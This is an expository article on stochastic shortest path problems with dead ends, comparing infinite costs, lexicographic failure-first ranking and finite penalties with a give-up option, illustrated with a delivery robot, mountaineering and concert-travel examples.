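# Finite penalties and infinite costs for catastrophic outcomes: when both criteria choose the same policy

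## Why an infinite cost for catastrophe gives no ranking of policies

Mathematical models of planning can represent a catastrophe with an infinite cost or a finite penalty. The planner, a person or a computer program, chooses actions whose results depend partly on chance, and some of those results are irreversible, such as a robot falling down a stairwell or a climber dying. A finite penalty counts such an outcome as, say, 10,000 hours of lost time, so the planner accepts a little more risk if the saving is big enough. An infinite cost makes all options equally bad if each carries some risk of catastrophe. To rule out trading risk for savings and still rank the options, theorists instead compare the chance of failure first, and compare ordinary cost only between options that tie. In a large class of problems, this ranking and a finite penalty lead to exactly the same choices once the penalty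 passes a certain size.

The mathematics comes mostly from probabilistic planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, and from optimal control theory. Both fields use the Markov decision process, a model with a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state has a cost and a probability of leading to each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

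### A robot, a door and a stairwell

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a loading dock to an office, its goal, and that cost is time in minutes. At the dock it has two actions. It can push the door to the corridor, which takes one minute and works half of the time; if the door sticks, the robot is still at the dock. Or it can cut across the landing at the top of the stairs, which takes four minutes and is equally likely to end in the office or at the bottom of the stairwell. In the corridor its only action is to drive on for eight minutes, with a 99% chance of reaching the office and a 1% chance of slipping into the stairwell. The bottom of the stairwell is a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal.

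A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The robot can push the door until it opens and then drive on (the corridor policy), or cut across the landing (the landing policy). The failure probability f(π) is the chance that the robot never reaches the goal under π, which is 0.01 for the corridor policy and 0.5 for the landing policy. The running cost c(π) is the expected ordinary cost until the robot reaches either the goal or a dead end, averaged over all runs, with no penalty for failure. It is 4 for the landing policy. Under the corridor policy, each push takes a minute, and the robot always needs one push, needs a second half of the time and needs a third a quarter of the time. The door therefore takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 minutes on average, and eight minutes of driving bring the running cost to 10. The average is finite even though the door may stick for any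 length of time, because the chance that it is still stuck halves with each push.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

If every action had a certain result, the robot would face the ordinary problem of finding the shortest path on a map. When results depend on chance, this becomes a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), which is to find the policy that reaches the goal with the least expected total cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave the standard analysis in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991). They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

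On an ordinary map, the condition on improper policies amounts to saying that every loop that misses the destination has positive length. Without it, a planner who minimises cost might do best by going round in circles. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor, in a model where the actions themselves have no cost. A policy can then insert the control rods and raise them again for ever at zero cost, so the problem is not an SSP.

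So infinity has a useful job in an SSP. Policies that may never arrive get an infinite cost, at least one policy has a finite cost, and minimising expected cost throws out the ones that may never arrive. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that, under their conditions, the least expected costs are the only solution of Bellman's equation,

J(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ],

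with J = 0 at the goal. Here J(s) is the least expected cost from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the cost of being in a state is the cost of the best action there plus the average cost of wherever that action leads. They also proved that some proper policy achieves these least costs.

The robot has no proper policy, since both of its routes can end in the stairwell.

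### Arithmetic with an infinite cost

Now put an infinite cost on the stairwell. Calculating with ∞ takes some conventions, and the usual ones come from measure theory. As the course handout *Conventions regarding infinity* lists them, adding any real number to ∞ gives ∞, multiplying ∞ by any positive number gives ∞, and ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. The expected costs of the two policies are then

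corridor: 10 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

landing: 4 + 0.5 × ∞ = ∞

and the two policies tie. A fiftyfold difference in risk has vanished, and so has the difference in time: a robot that dawdled for a thousand minutes in the corridor would have the same expected cost, as would one that drove straight down the stairs. It does not help to ask by how much one policy beats the other, because that difference is ∞ − ∞.

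Under Bellman's equation, the infinite cost of failure spreads to earlier states. With J = ∞ at the bottom of the stairwell, the corridor has cost 8 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. At the dock, pushing the door leads to the corridor half of the time, and cutting across the landing leads to the stairwell half of the time, so both actions have infinite expected cost and both attain the minimum. Someone who assigns failure an infinite cost presumably wants to accept almost any other cost to avoid it, but under this criterion a 1% chance of failure is no better than certain failure.

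Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of a group climbing Mount Everest. They suppose that any human assigns an infinite cost to their own death. Every plan for the climb carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost, and minimising expected cost can't help the group choose between them. Waiting at camp for a storm to pass has the same expected cost as walking into it. Staying at home also has an infinite cost in this model, because failure means never reaching the goal, which here is the summit.

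Pascal's wager has the same problem with an infinite reward in place of an infinite cost. It argues that if there is any positive probability that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, then wagering for God has infinite expected utility and reason requires it. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, replies that one could also toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if a die lands on a particular number, because a sixth of infinity is also infinity. Going for a beer has infinite expected utility too, if there is some chance that the drinker will end up wagering for God. Hájek points out that Pascal's argument favours every act equally because it doesn't depend on the exact probability that God exists. He takes this to refute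 either decision theory or its use of infinite utilities "understood naively".

In some number systems, a small fraction of an infinite quantity is smaller than a large fraction of it. Hájek uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω with ω/6 less than ω/2. If the stairwell costs ω, the corridor policy costs 10 + 0.01ω and the landing policy costs 4 + 0.5ω, so the corridor policy has the lower total. As long as the probabilities and running costs are ordinary real numbers, comparing c + fω with c′ + f′ω means comparing the failure probabilities f and f′ first, and the running costs c and c′ only if those are equal. A planner who adopts ω has therefore replaced the ordinary infinite cost with this two-step ranking.

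### Where the infinity comes from

Assigning an infinite cost to the stairwell is a judgement about how bad it is to end up there, but the robot's expected cost can be infinite without any such judgement. If every minute until arrival adds 1 to the cost, a robot that falls and never arrives accumulates 1 + 1 + 1 + … without limit. At the sticking door the terms shrank because the chance of still waiting halved with each push, whereas a robot at the bottom of the stairs is certain to remain there. If the probability of falling is 1%, the expected cost is therefore infinite, even if the owner would not mind losing both the parcel and the robot.

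*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) includes an example with four policies. Two reach the goal with probability 0.95, one reaches it with probability 0.05, and the last stays at the start forever. When there is no cost for staying in the dead end, from which the goal can't be reached, the two safer policies have expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The risky one has an expected cost of −0.9 because its first action has a negative cost, which acts as a reward, and the idle one has an infinite cost. Minimising expected cost therefore selects the policy that fails 95% of the time. If each step in the dead end instead has a cost of one, all four policies have infinite expected cost, so the criterion can't rank them even though their probabilities of reaching the goal are unchanged.

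The running cost c(π) avoids accumulating costs forever by stopping the count at the dead end. This is harder in practice than it sounds because, as Kolobov and colleagues note, the planner has to infer which states are dead ends while planning. It also adds no cost for failure, so the robot compares 4 minutes with 10 and heads for the landing, where it has an even chance of falling. The planner therefore has to add a separate cost for failure. If that cost is infinite, the tie returns, even though costs no longer accumulate at the dead end.

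### Avoidable and unavoidable dead ends

Suppose the building also has a lift, which takes 30 minutes and never fails. Measure theory conventionally treats zero times infinity as zero, so the lift policy costs 30 + 0 × ∞ = 30. The other two policies cost ∞, so the robot takes the lift. If a ramp outside is just as safe but takes 45 minutes, the robot still takes the lift because its ordinary cost is lower. With an infinite cost for catastrophe, the robot therefore has a definite choice whenever at least one policy has no risk. It chooses the zero-risk policy with the lowest ordinary cost.

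Even with the lift, the robot's task is not quite an SSP as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis define it, because they require a policy that reaches the goal from every state, and no policy does so from the stairwell. Kolobov and colleagues therefore define a separate class, SSPs with avoidable dead ends, in which the starting state is known and some policy is certain to reach the goal from there. The starting state matters because a robot already in the corridor of the same building has no safe option.

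Some search algorithms for such problems use the infinite cost directly. They start with estimates that are too low for every state and revise them upwards. The estimates for dead ends grow without limit while the others settle, so the algorithms rule out routes through dead ends. Value iteration, the textbook method, recalculates the estimate for every state with Bellman's equation until the estimates stop changing. It never finishes on these problems because the estimates for dead ends keep changing.

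Even where a safe policy exists, an infinite cost gives only a partial ranking. All policies with some risk tie, however small or large the risk. A lift that took a year would still beat a corridor with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall. The lift's ranking also depends on its failure probability being exactly zero. If an inspector found that the cable breaks once in a billion rides, the expected cost of taking the lift would rise from 30 minutes to infinity, and if the ramp were closed, the lift would tie with the landing. Hájek reports that many writers on probability think a rational agent should assign probability zero only to contradictions. If they are right, a policy has no risk only in a model where some small probability has been rounded down to zero.

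In many applications, the model contains no safe policy. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) gives two examples. Firefighting drones fly through turbulent wind and moving obstacles towards a wildfire, and any collision means a crash with no recovery. A robotic arm in a factory may break a one-of-a-kind component. When every policy has some probability of failure, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them.

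Kolobov and colleagues propose two fixes, and Hájek arrives at counterparts of both for the wager. The planner can rank policies by failure probability first and use ordinary cost only to choose among those that fail least often. Or the planner can assign a finite penalty D to failure and minimise the expected total, c(π) + D·f(π).

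## Ranking policies by failure probability first and cost second

The lexicographic criterion ranks policies the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, using the second only to break ties. Policy π ranks above policy π′ if f(π) < f(π′), or if f(π) = f(π′) and π has the lower cost. The robot at the loading dock therefore takes the corridor, which fails 1% of the time, rather than the landing, which fails half of the time. It would do so even if the landing saved six hours instead of six minutes. The criterion also ranks the lift whose cable breaks once in a billion rides above the landing, whereas an infinite cost ranked the two equally.

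Cost matters only when two policies have exactly the same failure probability. Such ties are common in planning models because many policies face the same hazard and differ only in what they do before or after it. A robot that waits three minutes before it first pushes the door has the same 1% chance of falling as one that pushes at once, so the cost comparison rules out waiting. When the probabilities differ, a planner who follows the criterion will accept a year's delay to lower the failure probability from 1% to 0.9999%. This is one reason some theorists prefer criteria that tolerate a set level of risk.

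### Two meanings of "cheaper"

When some runs fail, there are two natural ways to average a policy's cost. Kolobov and colleagues use the conditional cost, the expected ordinary cost over only the runs that reach the goal. They give each policy an ordered pair, its goal probability and its conditional cost, and compare the costs only if the probabilities are equal. If no run reaches the goal, there is nothing to average, so they set the conditional cost to zero, and all policies that never reach the goal tie. They call the resulting problem iSSPUDE, an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty.

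Teichteil-Königsbuch published the same ranking in the same year as stochastic safest and shortest path problems (S3Ps). These allow more kinds of cost than iSSPUDE, including loops with a negative cost. In the four-policy example from the previous section, the two safer policies have the same failure probability. Their conditional costs are about 1.05 and 2.05, so the first ranks higher, and it still does if every step in the dead end has a cost of one.

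The alternative is the running cost. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, propose a criterion called Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP), which selects the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest goal probability. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, explain how it differs from iSSPUDE: MCMP includes the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable, and iSSPUDE leaves that cost out. The two averages are related by

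c(π) = (1 − f(π)) × conditional cost + f(π) × average cost of a failed run.

The two average costs happen to be equal for the corridor policy. Any slip occurs during the eight-minute drive, and the model counts all eight minutes even when the robot slips, so failed and successful runs both have an average cost of 10 minutes.

The two averages can also rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose policies A and B both reach the goal with probability 1/3, so they tie in the first stage of the ranking. Suppose also that their successful and failed runs have the average costs below. The formula above gives their running costs.

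| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal probability | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conditional cost | 16/3 | 4 |
| Average cost of a failed run | 7/3 | 4 |
| Running cost | 10/3 | 4 |

iSSPUDE and S3P select policy B, because its successful runs are cheaper. MCMP selects policy A. Over 300 runs, of which about 100 succeed, policy A costs 1,000 in total and policy B costs 1,200. Policy B saves about 133 on the successes and loses about 333 on the failures.

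### Whether to count the cost of failed runs

Teichteil-Königsbuch argues that the cost of failed runs distorts the choice between equally safe policies, and tests this on a small grid. An agent can reach its goal through either of two pairs of doors. Each crossing makes the goal vanish for good with probability 0.25, so both ways succeed equally often. One way is shorter, but if the goal vanishes there, every later move costs more. Two standard algorithms minimised cost over all runs, with a discount on later costs to keep the totals finite. They chose the longer way because moves there cost less after a failure. Their policies therefore had the best goal probability but a needlessly high cost on successful runs.

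This is a good argument against counting moves made in a dead end, but not against the running cost, which also excludes them. The two versions of the criterion differ only in how they treat the cost the agent incurs before it fails.

The Everest example shows why one might leave that out too. Suppose two routes are equally deadly and successful climbs take equally long on both, but deaths happen on the first day on the first route and near the summit on the second. The first route has the lower running cost because its victims spend fewer days climbing. A group that assigns death an infinite cost is unlikely to count this as an advantage. The two routes have the same conditional cost.

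The running cost looks more sensible for the firefighting drones. A fire service that sends out hundreds of flights pays for the fuel on all of them, including those that crash. If it compared policies by conditional cost, it would be indifferent between drones that crash after a minute and drones that crash after an hour, as long as the successful flights cost the same. The choice between the versions therefore depends on whether the resources still matter after a failure. They usually do when a planner repeats a task on a budget. The running cost is also the version that a large finite penalty can match.

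Conditional cost is also used to measure performance. Past International Planning Competitions, in which planning programs compete on a common set of problems, ranked entrants partly by how often they reached the goal and by their average cost when they did. On its own, however, conditional cost is a poor measure. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) defines it as the expected cost accumulated on runs that reach the goal, with all other runs counted as zero, divided by the probability of reaching the goal. The division does not change the ranking of policies with equal goal probabilities, but when the probabilities differ, conditional cost compares averages over different sets of runs. A policy that gives up whenever the task turns out to be hard can therefore have a very low conditional cost.

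### Solving the problem in two stages

Kolobov and colleagues compute the top-ranked policy state by state in two stages, first minimizing failure probability and then minimizing cost among the policies that remain. Listing and sorting every policy would take far too long, since a problem with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

The first stage ignores cost. For each state s, it finds P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve from s. This function satisfies

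P\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′),

with P\* = 1 at the goal. The best goal probability in a state is thus the average of the best goal probabilities in the next states, under the best action. The dead ends are the states where P\* is zero, so this stage also identifies them. For the robot, P\* is 0 in the stairwell and 0.99 in the corridor. At the dock, cutting across the landing gives 0.5. Pushing the door gives ½ × 0.99 + ½ × P\*(dock), which equals 0.99 when P\*(dock) is 0.99.

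The planner then deletes every action whose goal probability is below the maximum. At the dock, it deletes cutting across the landing and keeps pushing the door. Any policy that attains the highest goal probability uses only the remaining actions in the states it visits, because taking a deleted action even once would lower that probability, and no later action could make up the loss.

The second stage minimises cost over the remaining actions. For the conditional cost, the planner has to average over successful runs only, and a successful run is more likely to have passed through promising states. Kolobov and colleagues therefore replace each transition probability by

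Pr(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s),

which is the probability that the action led to s′, given that the run later reached the goal. This is an application of Bayes' rule.

Suppose an action takes one minute and leads with equal probability to a dry passage or a wet one. The best probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 from the dry passage and 0.3 from the wet one, so it is 0.6 before the action. Given that a run reaches the goal, the probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 for the dry passage and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25 for the wet one. If successful runs need another six minutes from the dry passage and another two from the wet one, the conditional cost is 1 + 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 6 minutes. Counting runs directly gives the same result. Of 100 runs, 45 reach the goal through the dry passage after seven minutes and 15 through the wet one after three, so 60 successful runs take 360 minutes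 in total. Using the original probabilities would instead give 5 minutes.

The new probabilities add up to one for each remaining action, because these are the actions for which Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′) equals P\*(s). For a deleted action they would add up to less. Transitions into dead ends get probability zero, so the dead ends drop out of the problem. Kolobov and colleagues prove that what is left is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. Value iteration solves it with the equation

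K(s) = min over remaining actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ (Pr(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s)) · K(s′) ],

where K(s) is the lowest conditional cost from s among the policies with the highest goal probability. They also prove that a deterministic policy, whose action depends only on the current state, attains both optima from every state at once.

For the running cost, the first stage and the deletion are the same, but the second stage keeps the original transition probabilities and treats each dead end as a stopping point with no further cost. In the two-passage example, a planner would then also need to know how long failed runs last in each passage.

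### How loops lead to a wrong goal probability

The first stage looks like routine value iteration, but loops can make it fail in two different ways. Suppose that the robot can also wait at the dock. Waiting leads back to the dock with certainty, so the equation for the dock becomes

P(dock) = max { P(dock), ½ · P(dock) + ½ × 0.99, 0.5 },

where the three terms belong to waiting, pushing and cutting across the landing. The value 0.99 solves this equation, but so do 0.995 and 1. If the robot could reach the office with certainty from the dock, then it could also do so after waiting, and the equation has no means of excluding this circular support.

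The outcome then depends on the starting estimates. If the planner starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere except at the goal, the estimate for the dock rises to 0.5, 0.745 and 0.8675, and approaches 0.99. If the planner starts with 1, the dock's estimate stays at 1, which would mean the robot is certain to arrive. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell can only stay there, so the stairwell's estimate also stays at 1 unless the planner first searches the map for states with no path to the goal and sets their estimates to 0.

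Starting with high estimates is still useful because heuristic search algorithms save time by ignoring parts of a problem that look unpromising even on optimistic estimates, and an optimistic estimate of a goal probability is a high one. To keep this advantage, Kolobov and colleagues add a check for traps, which are groups of states that keep one another's estimates high without leading to the goal. Whenever the estimates stop changing, the algorithm builds a graph of all the actions that currently look best and searches it for traps. If it finds one, it lowers the estimates there and continues.

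This kind of trap is an end component, a set of states in which an agent can stay forever by choosing suitable actions. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) describes the usual remedy for Markov decision processes, which is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that leave it. Merging is safe because the agent can move freely between the states in the component, so they all have the same best probability of reaching the goal. For the robot, merging removes the option of waiting, which leaves 0.99 as the only solution.

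Even the correct P\* is not enough to identify a good policy. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's four-policy example, the idle action leaves the best goal probability at 0.95, because the agent can still take a better action afterwards. The idle action is therefore not deleted, although a policy that always idles never reaches the goal. The second stage removes such policies if every action outside the goal has a strictly positive cost, since idling forever then has infinite cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the two-stage equations give an optimal policy under this condition. With zero-cost or negative-cost actions, an optimal policy still exists, but the equations may not find it.

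The other failure comes from stopping too soon, and it occurs even when the planner starts from 0. Consider a task in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, ends in a dead end with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. Success and failure are equally likely in the end, so the goal probability is 0.5. Value iteration gives 0.01 after one round and 0.0198 after two, and the increases keep shrinking. A common rule is to stop when a round changes the estimate by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the calculation stops after 115 rounds at about 0.45.

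Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the threshold has no general relation to the final error. This affected the programs that engineers use to verify probabilistic systems. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a test on a 41-state problem whose correct answer is 0.5. One such program, MRMC, returned 0, and another, PRISM, returned about 0.1943.

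A safer method, interval iteration, runs two calculations, one from below and one from above, and stops when their results are close enough. It first has to remove the end components, or the upper calculation may get stuck. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes a version with a correctness proof that extends down to the computer arithmetic. Sound value iteration, which Azeem and colleagues extend to problems with end components, also uses the probability that the outcome is still open. In the task above, the first round gives a success probability of 0.01 and a probability of 0.98 that the outcome is still open. Summing the repeated attempts as a geometric series immediately gives 0.01 / (1 − 0.98) = 0.5. Azeem and colleagues report that interval iteration needs 682 rounds on the same task to come within a millionth.

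Small errors matter more here than in most calculations because the lexicographic criterion depends on exact equality. If rounding makes one of two equally safe actions look safer by a trillionth, the planner deletes the other, which may have a much lower cost. Upper and lower bounds can prove that one action is safer than another, but they can't prove a tie unless the upper and lower bounds are equal. Calculating with exact fractions would show whether two actions tie, but Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the extra running time limits this to relatively small problems.

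### A linear program for the running cost

MCMP also has a solution that works with frequencies in place of estimates for each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Under the corridor policy the robot pushes the door twice on average, so x(dock, push) = 2. Let out(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over all actions in s, and let in(s) be the expected number of times that a transition leads into s:

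in(s) = Σ x(s′, a) · Pr(s | s′, a), summed over all states s′ and actions a.

Grover and colleagues give a linear program in these quantities for reaching a target with at least a required probability. With the highest goal probability as the requirement, and s₀ as the starting state, it becomes

minimise Σ x(s, a) · cost(s, a)

subject to

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for all states and actions,

out(s) − in(s) ≤ 0 for every state s other than the start and the goal,

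out(s₀) − in(s₀) ≤ 1,

Σ in(g) ≥ P\*(s₀), summed over the goal states g.

The objective is to minimise the running cost, which includes each action's cost every time the agent takes it. The second constraint prevents the agent from acting in a state more often than it enters that state, and the third counts the start of the run as one extra entry into the starting state. The last constraint requires the probability of reaching the goal to be as high as possible. In a solution, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / out(s).

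For the robot, the third constraint becomes ½ · x(push) + x(cut) ≤ 1, because half of the pushes lead back to the dock. The constraint for the corridor is x(drive) ≤ ½ · x(push), and the goal constraint is 0.99 · x(drive) + 0.5 · x(cut) ≥ 0.99. Only x(push) = 2, x(drive) = 1 and x(cut) = 0 satisfy all three, and the total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 8 = 10 minutes, as before.

The program can handle dead ends because its constraints are inequalities. In an SSP without dead ends they could be equations, since an agent that enters a state other than the goal always leaves it. A robot in the stairwell can only stay there, and each time it does so it re-enters the stairwell. An equation would require x(stay) to equal x(stay) plus the probability of falling, which is impossible unless that probability is zero. The inequality allows a run to end in the stairwell. It would also allow the robot to stop at the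 dock and save ten minutes, but that would violate the goal constraint. If actions in dead ends have positive costs, the minimum-cost solution ends the run there, so the planner doesn't have to identify the dead ends beforehand.

A similar program gives P\*(s₀) by keeping the first three constraints and maximising Σ in(g). The loops that cause errors in value iteration don't affect this result, because waiting at the dock adds equally to the entries and the exits and so cannot increase the number of arrivals at the office.

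The running-cost program needs only one number from the first stage, the best goal probability at the start. The reweighting method needs P\*(s) for every state that a successful run may visit, and Kolobov and colleagues found its first stage slow in practice. The slowdown relative to their finite-penalty method was greatest on problems where the agent can avoid failure altogether. If the goal probability is 1 everywhere, the optimistic estimates are correct from the beginning, but the algorithm still has to rule out traps by building a graph of every reachable state and every action in those states.

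Trevizan and colleagues solve the linear program with heuristic search to avoid working through the whole problem at once. In their 2017 experiments, this was up to an order of magnitude faster than the best earlier methods. Standard tests for such planners include Exploding Blocks World, in which putting down a block may set off an explosion, and tireworld, in which a car may get a flat tyre on its way to the goal.

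## Charging a finite penalty for failure

The finite-penalty criterion selects the policy with the smallest c(π) + D·f(π). Kolobov and colleagues illustrate it with someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers the concert only on the day. A chartered business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, at a very high price. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the person would have to change planes and would miss the concert if they missed the connection.

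Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket, so Kolobov and colleagues conclude that a rational traveller takes the airline. Suppose that the ticket cost $300, that the jet costs $9,000 and arrives late 1% of the time, and that the airline costs $200 and misses the connection a quarter of the time. With D = 300, the expected costs are

jet: 9,000 + 0.01 × 300 = 9,003

airline: 200 + 0.25 × 300 = 275.

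Under the lexicographic criterion, the traveller would charter the jet. The $300 for the ticket is spent whether or not the traveller arrives, and missing the connection means losing the evening. The ticket price is therefore a suitable value for D only if the evening is worth about $300.

### Why not charge the penalty at dead ends?

The obvious way to apply the criterion, charging D and stopping the process when the agent enters a dead end, has two problems. The first, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, is that the description of a planning problem marks the goals but not the dead ends. Some dead ends are hard to recognise. For example, a robot locked into one wing of a building can still move among a dozen rooms but can never reach the office.

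The other problem is that a state from which the goal is still reachable can cost more than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state with a single action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of this state is

ε(D + 1) + ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × D = εD + ε + D − εD = D + ε.

If D is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the action costs 10.01 and the state's expected cost is 10.01 + 990 = 1,000.01. An agent that could move to either this state or a dead end at the same cost would choose the dead end. The last attempt costs 10.01 but lowers the expected penalty by only 10, and when only dead ends stop the process, entering one is the only way to avoid the attempt.

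In any given problem, a large enough penalty removes the paradox, although for every penalty there is some problem in which it occurs. Kolobov and colleagues add that a larger penalty does not help, because the state always costs ε more than the dead end. That is true of their construction, in which the action's cost rises with D. If the action's cost stays at 10.01 and D rises to 2,000, the state costs 10.01 + 1,980 = 1,990.01, which is less than the dead end. In general, an action with a fixed cost k stops causing the paradox once D exceeds k/ε.

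### The give-up option

Kolobov and colleagues solve both problems by letting the agent give up. In any state where the expected cost of going on is D or more, the agent pays D and the process stops. Bellman's equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] },

with J = 0 at the goal as before. No state can now cost more than D. The state in the paradox costs exactly D, the same as a dead end, because the agent gives up there instead of paying for the attempt. If every action has a positive cost, the agent also has no reason to enter a dead end on purpose, since it can give up at once for D without paying for the move.

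For the concert, giving up means staying at home, which costs $300. The airline has an expected cost of $275, so it is only just worth taking. If the chance of missing the connection rose to one half, the airline's expected cost would be $200 + $150 = $350, and the traveller would stay at home. The cap applies to the expected cost from the current state onwards, so a single run can still cost more than D. A traveller who flies and misses the connection loses $500 in all.

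The resulting problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem. To show this, Kolobov and colleagues add to every state a "give up" action that costs D and leads to the goal with certainty. The first condition for an SSP is that some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and the policy of always giving up does so. Reaching the goal this way is only a formality, and the failure probability f(π) still counts giving up as a failure.

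The second condition is that policies which may go on forever have infinite expected cost. The original problem must ensure this, because the give-up option does not. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, therefore requires that, before any penalty is introduced, every policy has an infinite expected cost from any state where it may miss the goal. Suppose the robot at the bottom of the stairs incurs a cost of one unit for every minute it stays there. The equation for the stairwell is then J = min{D, 1 + J}. No finite number equals itself plus one, so the only solution is J = D, and the planner obtains the right value without identifying the stairwell as a dead end. The endless accumulation of costs, which made expected cost useless in the original problem, now makes the robot give up. If staying were free, the equation would be J = min{D,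 J}, which every number up to D satisfies, and the robot could lie there forever without incurring the penalty.

Since the new problem is an SSP, the standard algorithms work with almost no change. Value iteration converges from any starting estimates, though it may be slow. If the estimate for the stairwell starts at 0, it rises by one each round, so it takes D rounds to reach D. To test how much this matters, Kolobov raised the penalty from 500 to 500 million on 21 benchmark problems. Solving them took at most 1.5 times as long, because the program had a separate routine that identified most dead ends and set their cost to D immediately. When Kolobov switched off the program's informed starting estimates, including that routine, solution times rose by orders of magnitude. With them on, the finite-penalty method was at least ten times as fast as maximising the goal probability.

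Planning programs used the rule before anyone had developed a theory for it. The miniGPT package let users choose D and applied the capped equation in several of its algorithms. Finite penalties also appear in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds an action that moves the agent from any state to the goal at a fixed cost, so that an agent stuck in a dead end can start again. The agent takes this action at the end of every unsuccessful attempt, and the time allowed for an attempt is proportional to the penalty. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) introduces a version of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, that uses a finite penalty.

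### Abandoning an expensive goal

Because an agent can give up, the penalty also sets the highest expected cost it will accept to reach the goal. If the building has no lift, the robot at the loading dock can reasonably give up, cut across the landing or take the corridor. The expected cost of each choice, in minutes, depends on D as follows.

| Penalty D | Give up at the dock | Landing: 4 + 0.5D | Corridor: 10 + 0.01D | Cheapest choice |
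|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.05 | Give up |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10.1 | Landing |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 10.2 | Corridor |

As the penalty rises from 5 to 10 to 20, the failure probability of the chosen policy falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.01. At a penalty of 5 the robot never sets out, and at 10 it accepts an even chance of falling down the stairs.

An agent may abandon a goal that it is certain to reach. If the lift is the only way to the office, takes 30 minutes and never fails, a robot with a penalty of D = 20 minutes gives up at the dock, whereas a robot using the lexicographic criterion would take the lift. Whether giving up is a mistake depends on what D stands for. Leaving the parcel at the dock is sensible if delivering it is worth 20 minutes of the robot's time. It is a mistake if D was meant to express how bad it is to fall down the stairs, because the lift carries no such risk.

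The robot receives the same penalty D whether it stops at the dock or breaks in the stairwell. A shared penalty suits the concert example, where the traveller loses the evening either by staying at home or by missing the connection, but it suits catastrophes badly. Raising D also raises the penalty for stopping at the dock, which makes the robot more willing to set out.

A planner can avoid this by assigning a separate penalty to a safe stop. Suppose the penalty is 15 for leaving the parcel at the dock and 1,000 for a fall. The expected cost of taking the corridor is then 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20, so the robot stays at the dock. A larger penalty for a fall would raise the corridor's expected cost further.

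### Saving money by failing early

A low penalty can also favour a policy because its failures are cheap. Roche and colleagues give an example with two policies. The safe policy takes four steps that cost 5 each, so it always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. The risky policy begins with a step that costs 5 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.6. If it survives, it needs four more steps at 5 each, so its successful runs cost 25. The risky policy is therefore less likely to succeed and also more expensive when it does. With a penalty of 10, however, its expected cost is

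0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19,

which is less than 20. More than half of its runs end after a single step, and these cost only 15 each with the penalty included. Roche and colleagues call this a "failure-seeking bias".

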